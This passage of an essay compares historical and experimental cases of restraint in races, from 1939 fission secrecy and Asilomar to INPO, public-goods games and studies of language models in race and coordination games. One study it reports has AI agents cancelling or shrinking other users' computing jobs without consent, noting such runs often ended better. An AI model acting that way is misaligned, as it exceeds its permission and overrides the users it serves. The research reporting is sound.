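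In January 1939 physicists learned that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron strikes it. If each split, or fission, released enough new neutrons, a chain reaction would follow, and perhaps a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to keep their results secret. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Weart reconstructed from letters and telegrams how close Szilard came to succeeding.

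Authors would send papers to journals to establish who had discovered what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, disliked the idea but went along with his colleagues. Leading British physicists and a rival laboratory in Washington agreed too. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused, and on April 22 the journal *Nature* printed the team's estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began official research programmes.

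Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's 1945 history of the bomb project, attributed Joliot's refusal to a single published letter. Weart found more reasons. Joliot could hardly believe that every laboratory would keep an unprecedented pact, especially one that came to him from two refugees rather than Fermi, who had written to him in February without mentioning secrecy. He also worried that if others published first, the French might lose the credit and their funding. A player in a stag hunt would have the same worries, and a telegram from Fermi might have eased them. But assurances about his rivals would not have changed Joliot's other objections. He disapproved of secrecy in principle and doubted that private copies would stay out of German hands.

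The physicists succeeded a year later. A government committee on uranium declined to impose censorship and suggested that the physicists censor themselves. In June 1940, as France was falling, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee held back the sensitive ones and promised to publish them later with their original dates. Within weeks it controlled all American publication on fission. Fermi had already agreed, angrily, to withhold his finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made carbon suitable for a reactor. German scientists measured carbon's absorption wrongly, gave up on it, and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, but they never had enough.

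The physicists faced a shared danger in the war, and a few journal editors could stop nearly every important paper. Breit's scheme also protected the credit that Joliot had feared losing. But the physicists were keeping a secret from an enemy while they continued the research that led to the bomb. It is easier to cooperate to win a race, as they did, than to slow one.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1975

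In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, or put genes from animal viruses into them. No one is known to have broken the pause.

In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California to decide what should follow the pause. They replaced it with rules that required stricter containment for riskier experiments and continued to rule out the most dangerous work. Containment included using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. Some participants, including James Watson, wanted no restrictions. On one of the last evenings, lawyers explained that scientists could be liable for accidents,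 which seems to have helped undecided participants make up their minds.

Biologists began the pause themselves, but it lasted only about seven months, few laboratories could yet do the experiments, and everyone expected to resume. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the American work, issued binding guidelines for its grant holders in June 1976. Within a year, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, which was competing to clone the gene for insulin, had used a piece of DNA that the NIH had not yet approved. The team destroyed the results and repeated the work with approved material. The rules were under strain as soon as there was a commercial prize, and they held partly because the NIH could withdraw its money and Congress was considering laws that scientists expected to be stricter. The experiments proved safer than many had feared, and the NIH began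 relaxing its guidelines in 1979.

### Heritable genome editing

The gene-editing tool CRISPR, which cuts DNA at a chosen place, made it practical to alter human embryos in ways that their descendants would inherit. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the method was safe and society broadly agreed to it. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child from an embryo he had edited was born the next year.

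Several American scientists knew of He Jiankui's plans. Some advised him against them, but none spoke out publicly. Disapproval had deterred nearly everyone else in the field, but He seems to have expected admiration. More than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned him, but only after the births.

Governments then did most of the enforcing. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in December 2019 for practising medicine illegally, and China later made it a crime to implant edited embryos. When the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced similar plans in 2019, Russia's health ministry called them premature. In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists proposed a temporary global moratorium. Countries never agreed on one, but many had their own bans. Baylis and colleagues (2020) found that 75 of the 78 countries with a policy on heritable editing prohibited it,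 and none expressly allowed it.

The norm against heritable genome editing survived He Jiankui's breach, and no further births of edited children have come to light. It could survive because the direct harm was confined to three children. The norm now also faces commercial pressure. In 2025 an American start-up called Preventive raised money to study whether heritable editing can be made safe.

### Mirror life

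Many of the molecules of life could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands, but living things use one form almost exclusively. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and crops. They concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Several of the scientists had previously hoped to make them, according to the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genetics laboratory.

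So far scientists have heeded the call. In July 2026 BBC Science Focus's *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* reported no known attempt to make a mirror organism, although the European Union, the United States and China had funded such projects, some as recently as 2019. Funders are the obvious means of control because making one would cost about half a billion dollars and take ten to thirty years, according to The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*. Several American funders have said they will not pay for it, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, while Britain's main public funder has only added the subject to its guidance on research that others could misuse. A UNESCO bioethics committee has recommended a global moratorium, but it remains a proposal. In November 2026 *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein and colleagues) was still explaining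 the basic science so that officials could begin to discuss rules.

Biologists largely agree on the aim but have not agreed on a plan. The main dispute is over the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins. A mirror ribosome would make it easier to produce useful mirror proteins, which last longer in the body than ordinary ones, but would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. Sebastian Oehm, who works on mirror proteins and co-wrote a later warning, told BBC Science Focus that the limit on research should be set well short of the final danger, so that slightly exceeding it would not be disastrous.

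A few scientists doubt the danger. The biochemist David Perrin points out that some mirror fragments of protein have provoked strong immune responses in animals, and that several common antibiotics should work on mirror cells. If he is right, the call guards against a much smaller danger, but scientists still give up very little by obeying it. Nobody can yet build a mirror bacterium, so nobody has had to forgo a reward they could already obtain.

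### Nuclear plants after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission told the companies that ran nuclear plants to police themselves as well as accept stricter government rules. That December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) treated INPO as a surprising success for self-regulation. The title refers to the risk that one careless operator could ruin all the companies.

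After the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a possible model for oil drilling. INPO sent teams of about twenty people, some on loan from other companies' plants, to inspect each nuclear site every two years. It graded the sites from 1 (best) to 5, and once a year its president read the grades to all 26 chief executives in a private room. A chief executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it immediately.

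The companies' shared insurer also saw the grades and charged badly run plants more. Any company that left INPO would probably have lost its insurance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close a plant. From 1984 INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where employees were sleeping on the job. The owner's response did not satisfy the inspectors, and the commission ordered a shutdown. INPO then condemned the owner's plan for reopening, and several executives lost their jobs.

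The oil spill commission credited INPO with helping reduce emergency shutdowns and workers' exposure to radiation. INPO's contribution is hard to separate from that of the regulator, which also tightened its rules after 1979. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, has complained that some inspections were too lenient and that the companies pay for their own inspectors.

Nuclear companies had unusually strong reasons to care about each other's safety. The Price-Anderson Act, a US federal law, requires all reactor owners to contribute if damages from an accident at one plant exceed its private insurance. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, argues that the law made the plants one another's insurers. Most of the companies also sold electricity in regulated local markets, so they did not lose customers to less careful competitors.

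Electric companies did worse with coal ash, the toxic waste from coal-fired plants, because no regulator enforced their commitments. They opposed government rules and offered a voluntary plan, and the US Environmental Protection Agency held off on regulating. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee collapsed and released more than a billion gallons of ash. The dam's owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, also ran nuclear plants that INPO inspected.

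### The chemical industry's Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the 1980s the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. The industry's American trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1989 and required all its members to take part. The programme had six codes with more than a hundred recommended practices, but each company chose its own targets.

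King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether it worked, and compared it with INPO.

| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| **Members** | 26 companies (in 2010) | About 180 companies |
| **Who checked** | INPO staff and people from other plants | Each company checked itself |
| **Who saw the results** | All the chief executives and the insurer | The trade association |
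| **After a bad result** | Peer pressure, higher premiums, possible closure by the regulator | Offers of help; no expulsions |

King and Lenox used emissions reports for 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. Before 1990, members and non-members were reducing their emissions at about the same rate. In their company-level estimates for 1990 to 1996, the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points for non-members and about 2 for members. This may be because campaigners and officials turned their attention to companies outside the programme.

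In a second test, which compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business, members improved more slowly than non-members. This gap was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies. There is therefore good evidence that joining did not speed up improvement, but weaker evidence that it slowed it down. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would have made them appear to pollute more.

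Companies with high emissions for their line of business were more likely to join Responsible Care. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox 2004) discusses this problem of adverse selection, in which the worst performers join to share the others' good reputation. The paper's second problem is moral hazard, in which members stop trying once they have that reputation. Responsible Care was vulnerable to both because outsiders could not easily tell which members were following the codes. Antitrust law also limited how far the trade association could punish members. A trade association can repair an industry's reputation by advertising, without reducing pollution.

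The oil spill commission was more favorable, crediting executives at leading companies with pressing others to comply. The economists Gamper-Rabindran and Finger later found that joining raised plants' toxic pollution but reduced accidents, which partly supports both views. That makes sense if companies restrain themselves mainly where they would be harmed themselves, since an explosion damages the company's own plant while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people.

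The industry later replaced the codes and added outside checks, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King concluded that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often use independent inspectors.

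### The price of holding back

Governments had little part in the 1940 censorship or the 1974 pause, but each lasted only months before officials took over. A regulator backed INPO for decades. Chemical companies faced the threat of new laws, but no one checked whether they followed their own codes, so the threat gave them more reason to look responsible than to cut pollution.

All these restraints also required less sacrifice than a slowdown in frontier AI would, because an AI company that promised to pace itself would be promising to hold back its main product. The scientists who cooperated with Breit gave up prompt publication, and Berg's colleagues paused certain experiments for a few months. INPO cost its members $99 million in 2010, or slightly less than $1 million per reactor, and they went on selling electricity.

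In mirror biology, useful work is also unusually easy to separate from dangerous work. As Oehm told BBC Science Focus, "Mirror molecules are very useful and not very dangerous", while mirror bacteria are very dangerous and not very useful. AI developers cannot separate the two as easily, because the abilities that make a model useful for research or programming may also make it dangerous.

Like the nuclear companies, frontier AI developers are few, and their investors, insurers and suppliers of computing power could demand inspections as the nuclear insurer did. It is less clear that a serious accident at one developer would hurt the others. It might bring strict regulation on all of them, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power, or it might send that company's customers to its competitors. Developers have much more reason to inspect one another if they expect an accident to bring regulation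 on them all.

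## Experiments with people

Naval treaties, nuclear inspections and scientific norms differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which feature made the restraint last. In a laboratory, experimenters can change one feature, such as whether players can punish each other, and keep the rest the same. The players are often students, and they play for small sums of real money.

### Punishing free riders

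Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, had 112 students play a prisoner's dilemma in groups of four. In each round, every member received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common fund. Each token in the fund paid each of the four members 0.4 tokens, so contributing a token cost a member 0.6 tokens but gained the group as a whole 0.6. If everyone contributed everything, each ended the round with 32 tokens. If one member kept everything while the others contributed everything, that member ended with 44 and the others with 24.

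The students knew the game would last ten rounds. In half of the games they could do nothing about free riders. In the other half, they saw what each member had contributed and could then pay to reduce that member's income. One punishment point cost one token and took away 10 percent of the target's income for the round. Ten points cost 30 tokens and took away all of it.

| Average contribution (out of 20) | No punishment, all rounds | No punishment, last round | Punishment, all rounds | Punishment, last round |
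|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Same group throughout** | 7.5 | 3.2 | 17.0 | 18.2 |
| **New group each round** | 3.7 | 1.9 | 11.5 | 12.3 |

In the groups that stayed together, 53 percent of players contributed nothing in the last round without punishment, while 82.5 percent of the same people contributed everything in the last round with it. Contributions jumped as soon as punishment became available and dropped as soon as it was removed, whichever version a group played first.

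The students punished players who contributed little. In the fixed groups, a player who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the others' average lost about two thirds of the round's income. Selfish players would never have paid to punish someone in the last round, or someone they were unlikely to meet again. The threat of punishment should then have been empty in earlier rounds too, by the same backward reasoning that undermines cooperation in any game with a known end. Fehr and Gächter think that anger makes the threat credible.

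These groups had no central enforcer, but their members could punish one player without hurting the rest. Without that option, a player who resents a free rider can only stop contributing, which also hurts the members who cooperate. Barrett found the same weakness in global treaties. AI developers who were pacing themselves would have the same problem if one of them cheated and the others could respond only by racing again. Cutting off the cheat's supply of computer chips would be closer to the punishment in the experiment.

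Contributions can decline even if few players set out to free ride. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, showed that many people will contribute if others do, but want to contribute somewhat less than they do. If everyone gives 90 percent of what the others gave in the previous round, an average contribution of 10 tokens falls to about 4 by the tenth round. AI companies that each wanted to be only slightly less careful than their competitors could lower their standards in the same way.

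Punishment does not work everywhere. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran a similar game with 16 groups of participants around the world. In some places, players punished generous contributors about as much as free riders, and in some they did this enough to cancel the benefit of punishment.

### Talking before punishing

Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues studied a different game, based on shared resources such as fisheries. Each player divides tokens between an outside activity with a fixed return and a shared resource whose return falls as the group uses it more. *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom 1998) reports that groups with 10 tokens per member achieved 37 percent of the maximum gain from the resource. Groups with 25 tokens per member achieved −3 percent, slightly worse than if they had not used the resource at all.

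Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, let some groups talk, let others fine each other, and let a third set talk once and then fine each other. Groups that could talk took less from the shared resource and earned more, although theory predicted that talk would make no difference because nobody had to keep a promise. Fines without talk helped much less, partly because players spent so much on fining each other. Groups that talked and then chose to adopt a system of fines earned close to the maximum possible. The fines may not explain all of their success, since groups already inclined to cooperate may have been more willing to adopt them.

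Later experiments also suggest that punishment needs communication to work. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2016) found that punishment did not increase cooperation when the link between contributions and benefits was more complicated than in Fehr and Gächter's game. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) describes a computer game from Ostrom's team in which players collected tokens that grew back if enough were left. Penalties improved the harvest only when combined with communication. There is also some evidence that groups with a history of punishing each other are less likely to reach an agreement.

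A likely reason is that people need to agree on what each of them owes before they can tell who deserves punishment. In Fehr and Gächter's game, what each person owed was obvious, because everyone had 20 tokens and could see what the others gave. AI developers have no common measure of how much safety work is enough, so they would need to talk first. If antitrust law deters them from talking, as Felstead fears, it may block the step that helps most.

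### A disaster that everyone shares

In the games described so far, players who fail to cooperate earn less but do not face a catastrophe. *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change* (Milinski and colleagues, 2008) added the risk of one. Each member of a group of six started with €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a climate fund in each of ten rounds. If the group raised €120, members kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they lost everything they had left with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 percent, depending on the version.

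A player who gives a fair share of €20 keeps the other €20 if the group succeeds. A player who gives nothing in a group that fails keeps, on average, €4 when the risk of loss is 90 percent, €20 when it is 50 percent and €36 when it is 10 percent. So at 90 percent, even a selfish player should pay a fair share if everyone else does. The game is a kind of stag hunt in which each player can see what the others contribute.

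Even so, only five of the ten groups reached the target at 90 percent, one of ten at 50 percent, and none at 10 percent. In the 90 percent version, the groups raised about €118 on average, so the ones that failed generally came close. Many players seem to have waited for others to make up the difference. Unequal resources add another difficulty. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* reports a later run of the 90 percent version in which some players started with as little as €20 and others with as much as €60. The poorer players gave a larger share of their money.

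Communication helps in this game too. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* describes an experiment in which players who could share their mood and expectations did better. The messages helped cooperative players keep contributing when the group was behind, but did not change the behaviour of committed free riders.

Milinski's players knew exactly how much they had to raise. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested what happens when players don't know. Groups that knew the threshold could usually coordinate to avoid the disaster, and uncertainty about how much damage it would do made little difference. Cooperation collapsed when players did not know the threshold. They pledged less than their own proposals for the group required, and then contributed less than they had pledged.

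A simple calculation shows why. Suppose ten players each stand to lose €15 in a disaster, and that the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere within a range of w units. An extra unit of contribution within that range lowers the chance of disaster by 1/w. It therefore saves the player who pays for it €15/w, and saves the group ten times as much. If a unit costs €1, the results are:

| Width of the range (w) | Value of a unit to its contributor | Value to the group | Result |
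|---|---|---|---|
| **10 units** | €1.50 | €15.00 | Contributing pays |
| **100 units** | €0.15 | €1.50 | Prisoner's dilemma |

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested ranges of uncertainty about the tipping point on either side of a dividing line at 15 units. Groups often avoided the disaster when the range was narrow and almost never did when it was wide.

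This is discouraging for AI, because nobody knows at what level of capability a loss of control becomes likely. The calculation suggests that research could help by narrowing the range, which would make each party's restraint more valuable to that party. Players can also tolerate a wider range when the loss is greater, so parties who expected a loss of control to be catastrophic for themselves could cooperate under more uncertainty. A treaty that simply picked a capability limit would not have the same effect, because a developer that did not believe the danger began there could still gain by crossing it.

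### An AI race in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han reported a direct test of how people behave in a technological race. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for research volunteers, and analysed the choices of 338, of whom about 44 percent were South African and 11 percent Polish. Each participant received £2 plus a bonus of up to £5.

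The participants played in pairs, each in the role of a company. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5. They could see each other's past choices and positions. The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

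Players also earned points in each round. Each got 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. So apart from the risk, Unsafe was always the better choice, and both players did better if both chose Unsafe than if both chose Safe.

At the end of the race, a player who had won or tied could suffer a setback and lose all the points from that race. The chance of this was the player's share of Unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version. For example, someone who won the 60 percent version after choosing Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30 percent risk.

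The table gives the average earnings of players who make the same choice in every round, followed by what the participants did.

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both always Safe** | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| **Always Unsafe against always Safe** | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| **Always Safe against always Unsafe** | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| **Both always Unsafe** | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
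| **Number of participants** | 97 | 105 | 136 |
| **Unsafe choices from round 2 on** | 64% | 56% | 56% |

If these two strategies were the only ones, Unsafe would be the better choice against either strategy when the maximum risk is below about 51.5 percent, and Safe would be when it is above about 92.1 percent. Between those levels, the game is a stag hunt, in which each player does best by matching the other. This range includes the 60 and 90 percent versions. In the 10 percent version, both players earn slightly more if both play Unsafe than if both play Safe, so it is not a prisoner's dilemma.

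The two stag hunts require very different levels of trust. Under Askell and colleagues' formula, a player in the 60 percent version should choose Safe only if the rival is at least 68 percent likely to choose Safe too. In the 90 percent version, a 3 percent chance is enough. Participants nevertheless chose Unsafe equally often in both versions.

Real players can also switch between Safe and Unsafe during a race. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe choice wins the race by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, this carries a 10 percent risk of a setback and yields about 99 points on average, compared with 59 for staying Safe. Always choosing Safe is therefore not an equilibrium once players can use strategies that respond to each other. Fernández Domingos and Han add two versions of tit-for-tat, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe.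 Players then choose Unsafe in equilibrium when the maximum risk is 10 or 60 percent, while at 90 percent the only equilibrium is to start with Safe and copy the rival. This analysis predicts a large fall in Unsafe choices between 60 and 90 percent, but the only fall in the experiment was a small one between 10 and 60 percent.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60, and that a player's willingness to gamble would affect how often they chose Unsafe. Neither prediction held. They then searched the data for other patterns, but patterns found this way are weaker evidence because some appear by chance.

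The clearest result was that players tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. In the study's main models, a rival's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 1.8 to 2.4. But in the model planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the effect was less than half as large and narrowly missed statistical significance.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This effect was barely significant in one model (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest the opposite, that those who were ahead were more likely to choose it again. The experiment does not establish that falling behind makes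 people reckless, though it may well do so, and Stafford and colleagues' theory of laggards gives a reason to expect it.

This race differs from the one that worries AI researchers in who can be harmed. Here the setback strikes only a winner who took risks, so a loser is safe. In the 90 percent version, a participant can even do better by deliberately staying half a step behind a reckless rival. But if one developer lost control of a powerful AI system, its careful competitors and everyone else could suffer too. Participants who would have borne the whole loss themselves still chose Unsafe more than half the time. They might have been more careful if their choices had endangered other people, but they would also have had less reason to think that holding back would keep them safe.

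### Tabletop exercises

Tabletop exercises are closer to real politics but give the organisers less control. In one called Intelligence Rising, teams playing governments and AI companies choose investments and negotiate with each other, and facilitators work out the consequences. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games over four years, with players from government, industry and universities.

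Races between the teams were repeatedly destabilising, and companies' interests often clashed with those of their governments. Teams often reached international agreements, which then came under strain. Cybersecurity was often very important, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also used about 25 tabletop exercises to prepare *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025.

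Such games are good at revealing moves that planners had overlooked, but they are weak evidence about what governments would do. The rules and the facilitators' rulings reflect the organisers' beliefs, so if the organisers think that racing leads to disaster, races in the game will tend to end in disaster. Many players come because they already worry about AI, and none of them will lose an election or a company if they make concessions. Usually no comparison group plays under different rules, so nobody can tell whether an agreement collapsed because of its terms or because of the particular players.

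### From students to governments

Experiments in which students play for the price of a meal can disprove general claims. Fehr and Gächter's results, for example, contradict the claims that people never cooperate without a central enforcer and that they never pay to punish a cheat. Such experiments cannot show how often a government or company would cooperate, because its situation differs in too many other ways.

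Cheating could bring much larger rewards in an AI race than in these experiments. A lone free rider in Fehr and Gächter's game got 44 tokens instead of 32, while the winner of an AI race might hope for lasting dominance. Companies and states also act as groups, and *Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut et al., 2003), a review of decades of experiments, found that groups generally competed harder against each other than individuals did. Chief executives answer to investors and presidents answer to voters, and many of these leaders reached their positions by competing.

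Some of the other differences favour cooperation. Leaders of AI companies know each other, can negotiate for months and can hire people to work out the consequences of a deal, whereas most participants in these experiments were anonymous and had a few minutes to learn the rules. *Appropriate from a Common Pool Resource* (2014) also mentions experiments with people who earn their living from shared resources, rather than students, though they too were individuals playing for modest sums.

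The differences between versions of a game are probably a better guide to how AI developers would behave than the levels of cooperation. It is reasonable to expect that letting developers talk would help and that uncertainty about the danger threshold would hurt, because both findings come from several experiments and have plausible explanations. The experiments do not show that developers will cut corners 56 percent of the time. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest adding monitoring, commitments and a coordinated slowdown to their race, which would test the main proposals for pacing AI more directly.

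## How AI agents behave in cooperation problems

Companies and governments increasingly take advice from AI systems and use them to act on their behalf. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks on its own by using software tools. Tran and Yu (2026) note in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* that such agents are beginning to set prices, bid and negotiate for firms, and Cobben and colleagues note that armed forces are starting to use them too. If a developer asks a model whether to trust a rival's pause, or a government uses agents to watch for violations, restraint will depend partly on how those systems handle cooperation problems.

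### The race game with AI players

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the race game that Fernández Domingos and Han had tested on people. In this game, Unsafe development is faster but may make the winner lose everything. Each model raced against a copy of itself, with a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The table compares their first five rounds with those of the human participants and shows the most common of four rough styles of play in each group.

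| Players | Unsafe choices | Commonest style | Share playing that way |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5-nano** | 17% | Cautious start | 99% |
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 22% | Cautious start | 78% |
| **Claude Opus 5** | 33% | Cautious start | 67% |
| **GPT-5.4-nano** | 54% | Cautious start | 52% |
| **People** | 56% | Aggressive start, then copying the rival | 50% |
| **Three Gemini models** | 73–83% | Aggressive start, then copying the rival | 77–83% |

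At every level of risk, some people almost always chose Safe and others almost always chose Unsafe, while most of the models chose Safe at rates within a narrow range. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but people responded mainly to their rival's previous move, and GPT-5.4-nano hardly responded to it.

Claude Opus 5 responded most sharply to risk. It chose Unsafe almost every time when the risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. It chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time on average, so it can only rarely have done so at 60 percent risk. With this game's payoffs, two players maximising their combined earnings would choose in much the same way. But Opus 5 was playing against a copy of itself, so this does not show how it would treat a rival that exploited its caution.

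Instructions made a larger difference. Pham and colleagues described the company's executive in the prompt as more or less willing to take risks. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model, so a company can apparently make an AI adviser more aggressive through the prompt. Among people, a measured willingness to gamble barely predicted how they played.

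In races with three to five companies, the companies split 4 points each round in proportion to their speed, and each company that chooses Safe loses 1 point. With three, four and five companies, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. We can learn little from these figures about the effect of extra competition, because adding companies also changes the payoffs. For example, if five companies all choose Safe, each has a net loss of 0.2 points a round.

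It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues report a full comprehension test only for an older, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but correctly worked out how a move changed the race only 22 percent of the time. The newer models would probably do better, though several of the seven are small, cheap versions rather than their makers' best.

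### Realistic dilemmas

Cobben and colleagues put the basic games into realistic stories, whereas the race game has obvious points and prizes. For each pairing of an AI risk with a game that might fit it, GPT-5.1 wrote a scenario from both sides' points of view and chose payoffs to match. It then graded each scenario on realism and on whether it had the structure of the intended game. The 1,535 scenarios that passed make up GT-HarmBench, and include 490 prisoner's dilemmas, 379 games of Chicken and 317 stag hunts.

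Fifteen models each played both sides. They made the choice that was best for the two sides together in 61 percent of cases, but the rate varied widely by model and game.

| Socially best choices | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude 4.5 Opus** | 98% | 70% | 92% |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 84% | 84% | 87% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 59% | 31% | 91% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 18% | 85% | 91% |
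| **DeepSeek V3.2** | 8% | 26% | 87% |
| **Grok 4.1 Fast** | 2% | 20% | 54% |
| **Average of all 15** | 47% | 57% | 77% |

Gemini 3 Flash roughly followed game theory, defecting in the prisoner's dilemma and cooperating in the stag hunt. GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus instead cooperated less in stag hunts than in prisoner's dilemmas. If the AI race is a stag hunt, a government that asked GPT-5.2 for advice would usually be told not to risk cooperating. More capable models were not consistently more cooperative. When different models played each other, the rate of socially best choices fell by 6 percentage points on average, and the more cooperative models bore most of the loss.

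Wording mattered here too. Adding numerical payoffs to the stories lowered the rate by about 11 percentage points. When the prompt contained only the numbers, models defected in 91 percent of prisoner's dilemmas. A model that seems cooperative when it reads a story may therefore defect when given a payoff table.

Cobben and colleagues also told six of the models that the two sides could exchange messages, sign contracts, make side payments, face penalties for breaking an agreement, or follow a trusted mediator's advice. The mediator raised the rate most, by 31 points, while contracts raised it by only 3. In Chicken, crashes rose from 6 percent of games to 38 percent with contracts and 26 percent with messages, as models often went straight once they heard that the other side would swerve.

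The mediator could only recommend actions, so its success suggests that coordination may sometimes work without force. But the experiment gave the models a description of a mediator and did not require them to agree on one or consider whether it was honest.

### Separate agents for separate users

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied longer tasks in which several users need the same scarce resource. It compared giving each user a personal agent with having a single coordinator serve everyone. In one task, 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight computing budget that cannot cover all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64 percent of the best possible result. Personal agents achieved 30 percent if they could message each other and 7 percent if they could not.

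Much of this loss looks like inaction rather than defection. As teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol that took any action fell from 82 to 25 percent. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models also cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while those running on Opus 5 never did. Runs with this kind of interference usually ended better for the group.

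Communication did not always help. In a task about scheduling urgent patients at a clinic, Opus 5's agents succeeded 81 percent of the time when they could only read shared notes and 70 percent when they could also message each other. In a task about group orders and bookings, agents often checked out before reading a message about what another user wanted. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed attempts with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With the rule, 73 percent of Opus 5's failed attempts succeeded when rerun, compared with 46 percent without it.

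In the computing task, Claude teams of every size also did better when an extra agent with no jobs of its own led the others, even if it could only advise. This result is more useful for AI governance than the success of the single coordinator, because rival developers would have to hand over their secrets and priorities to such a coordinator. But voluntary advice has limits. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that an agent that conserves a shared resource quickly loses out to agents that do not, so the organisations involved need common rules.

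### When nobody is responsible

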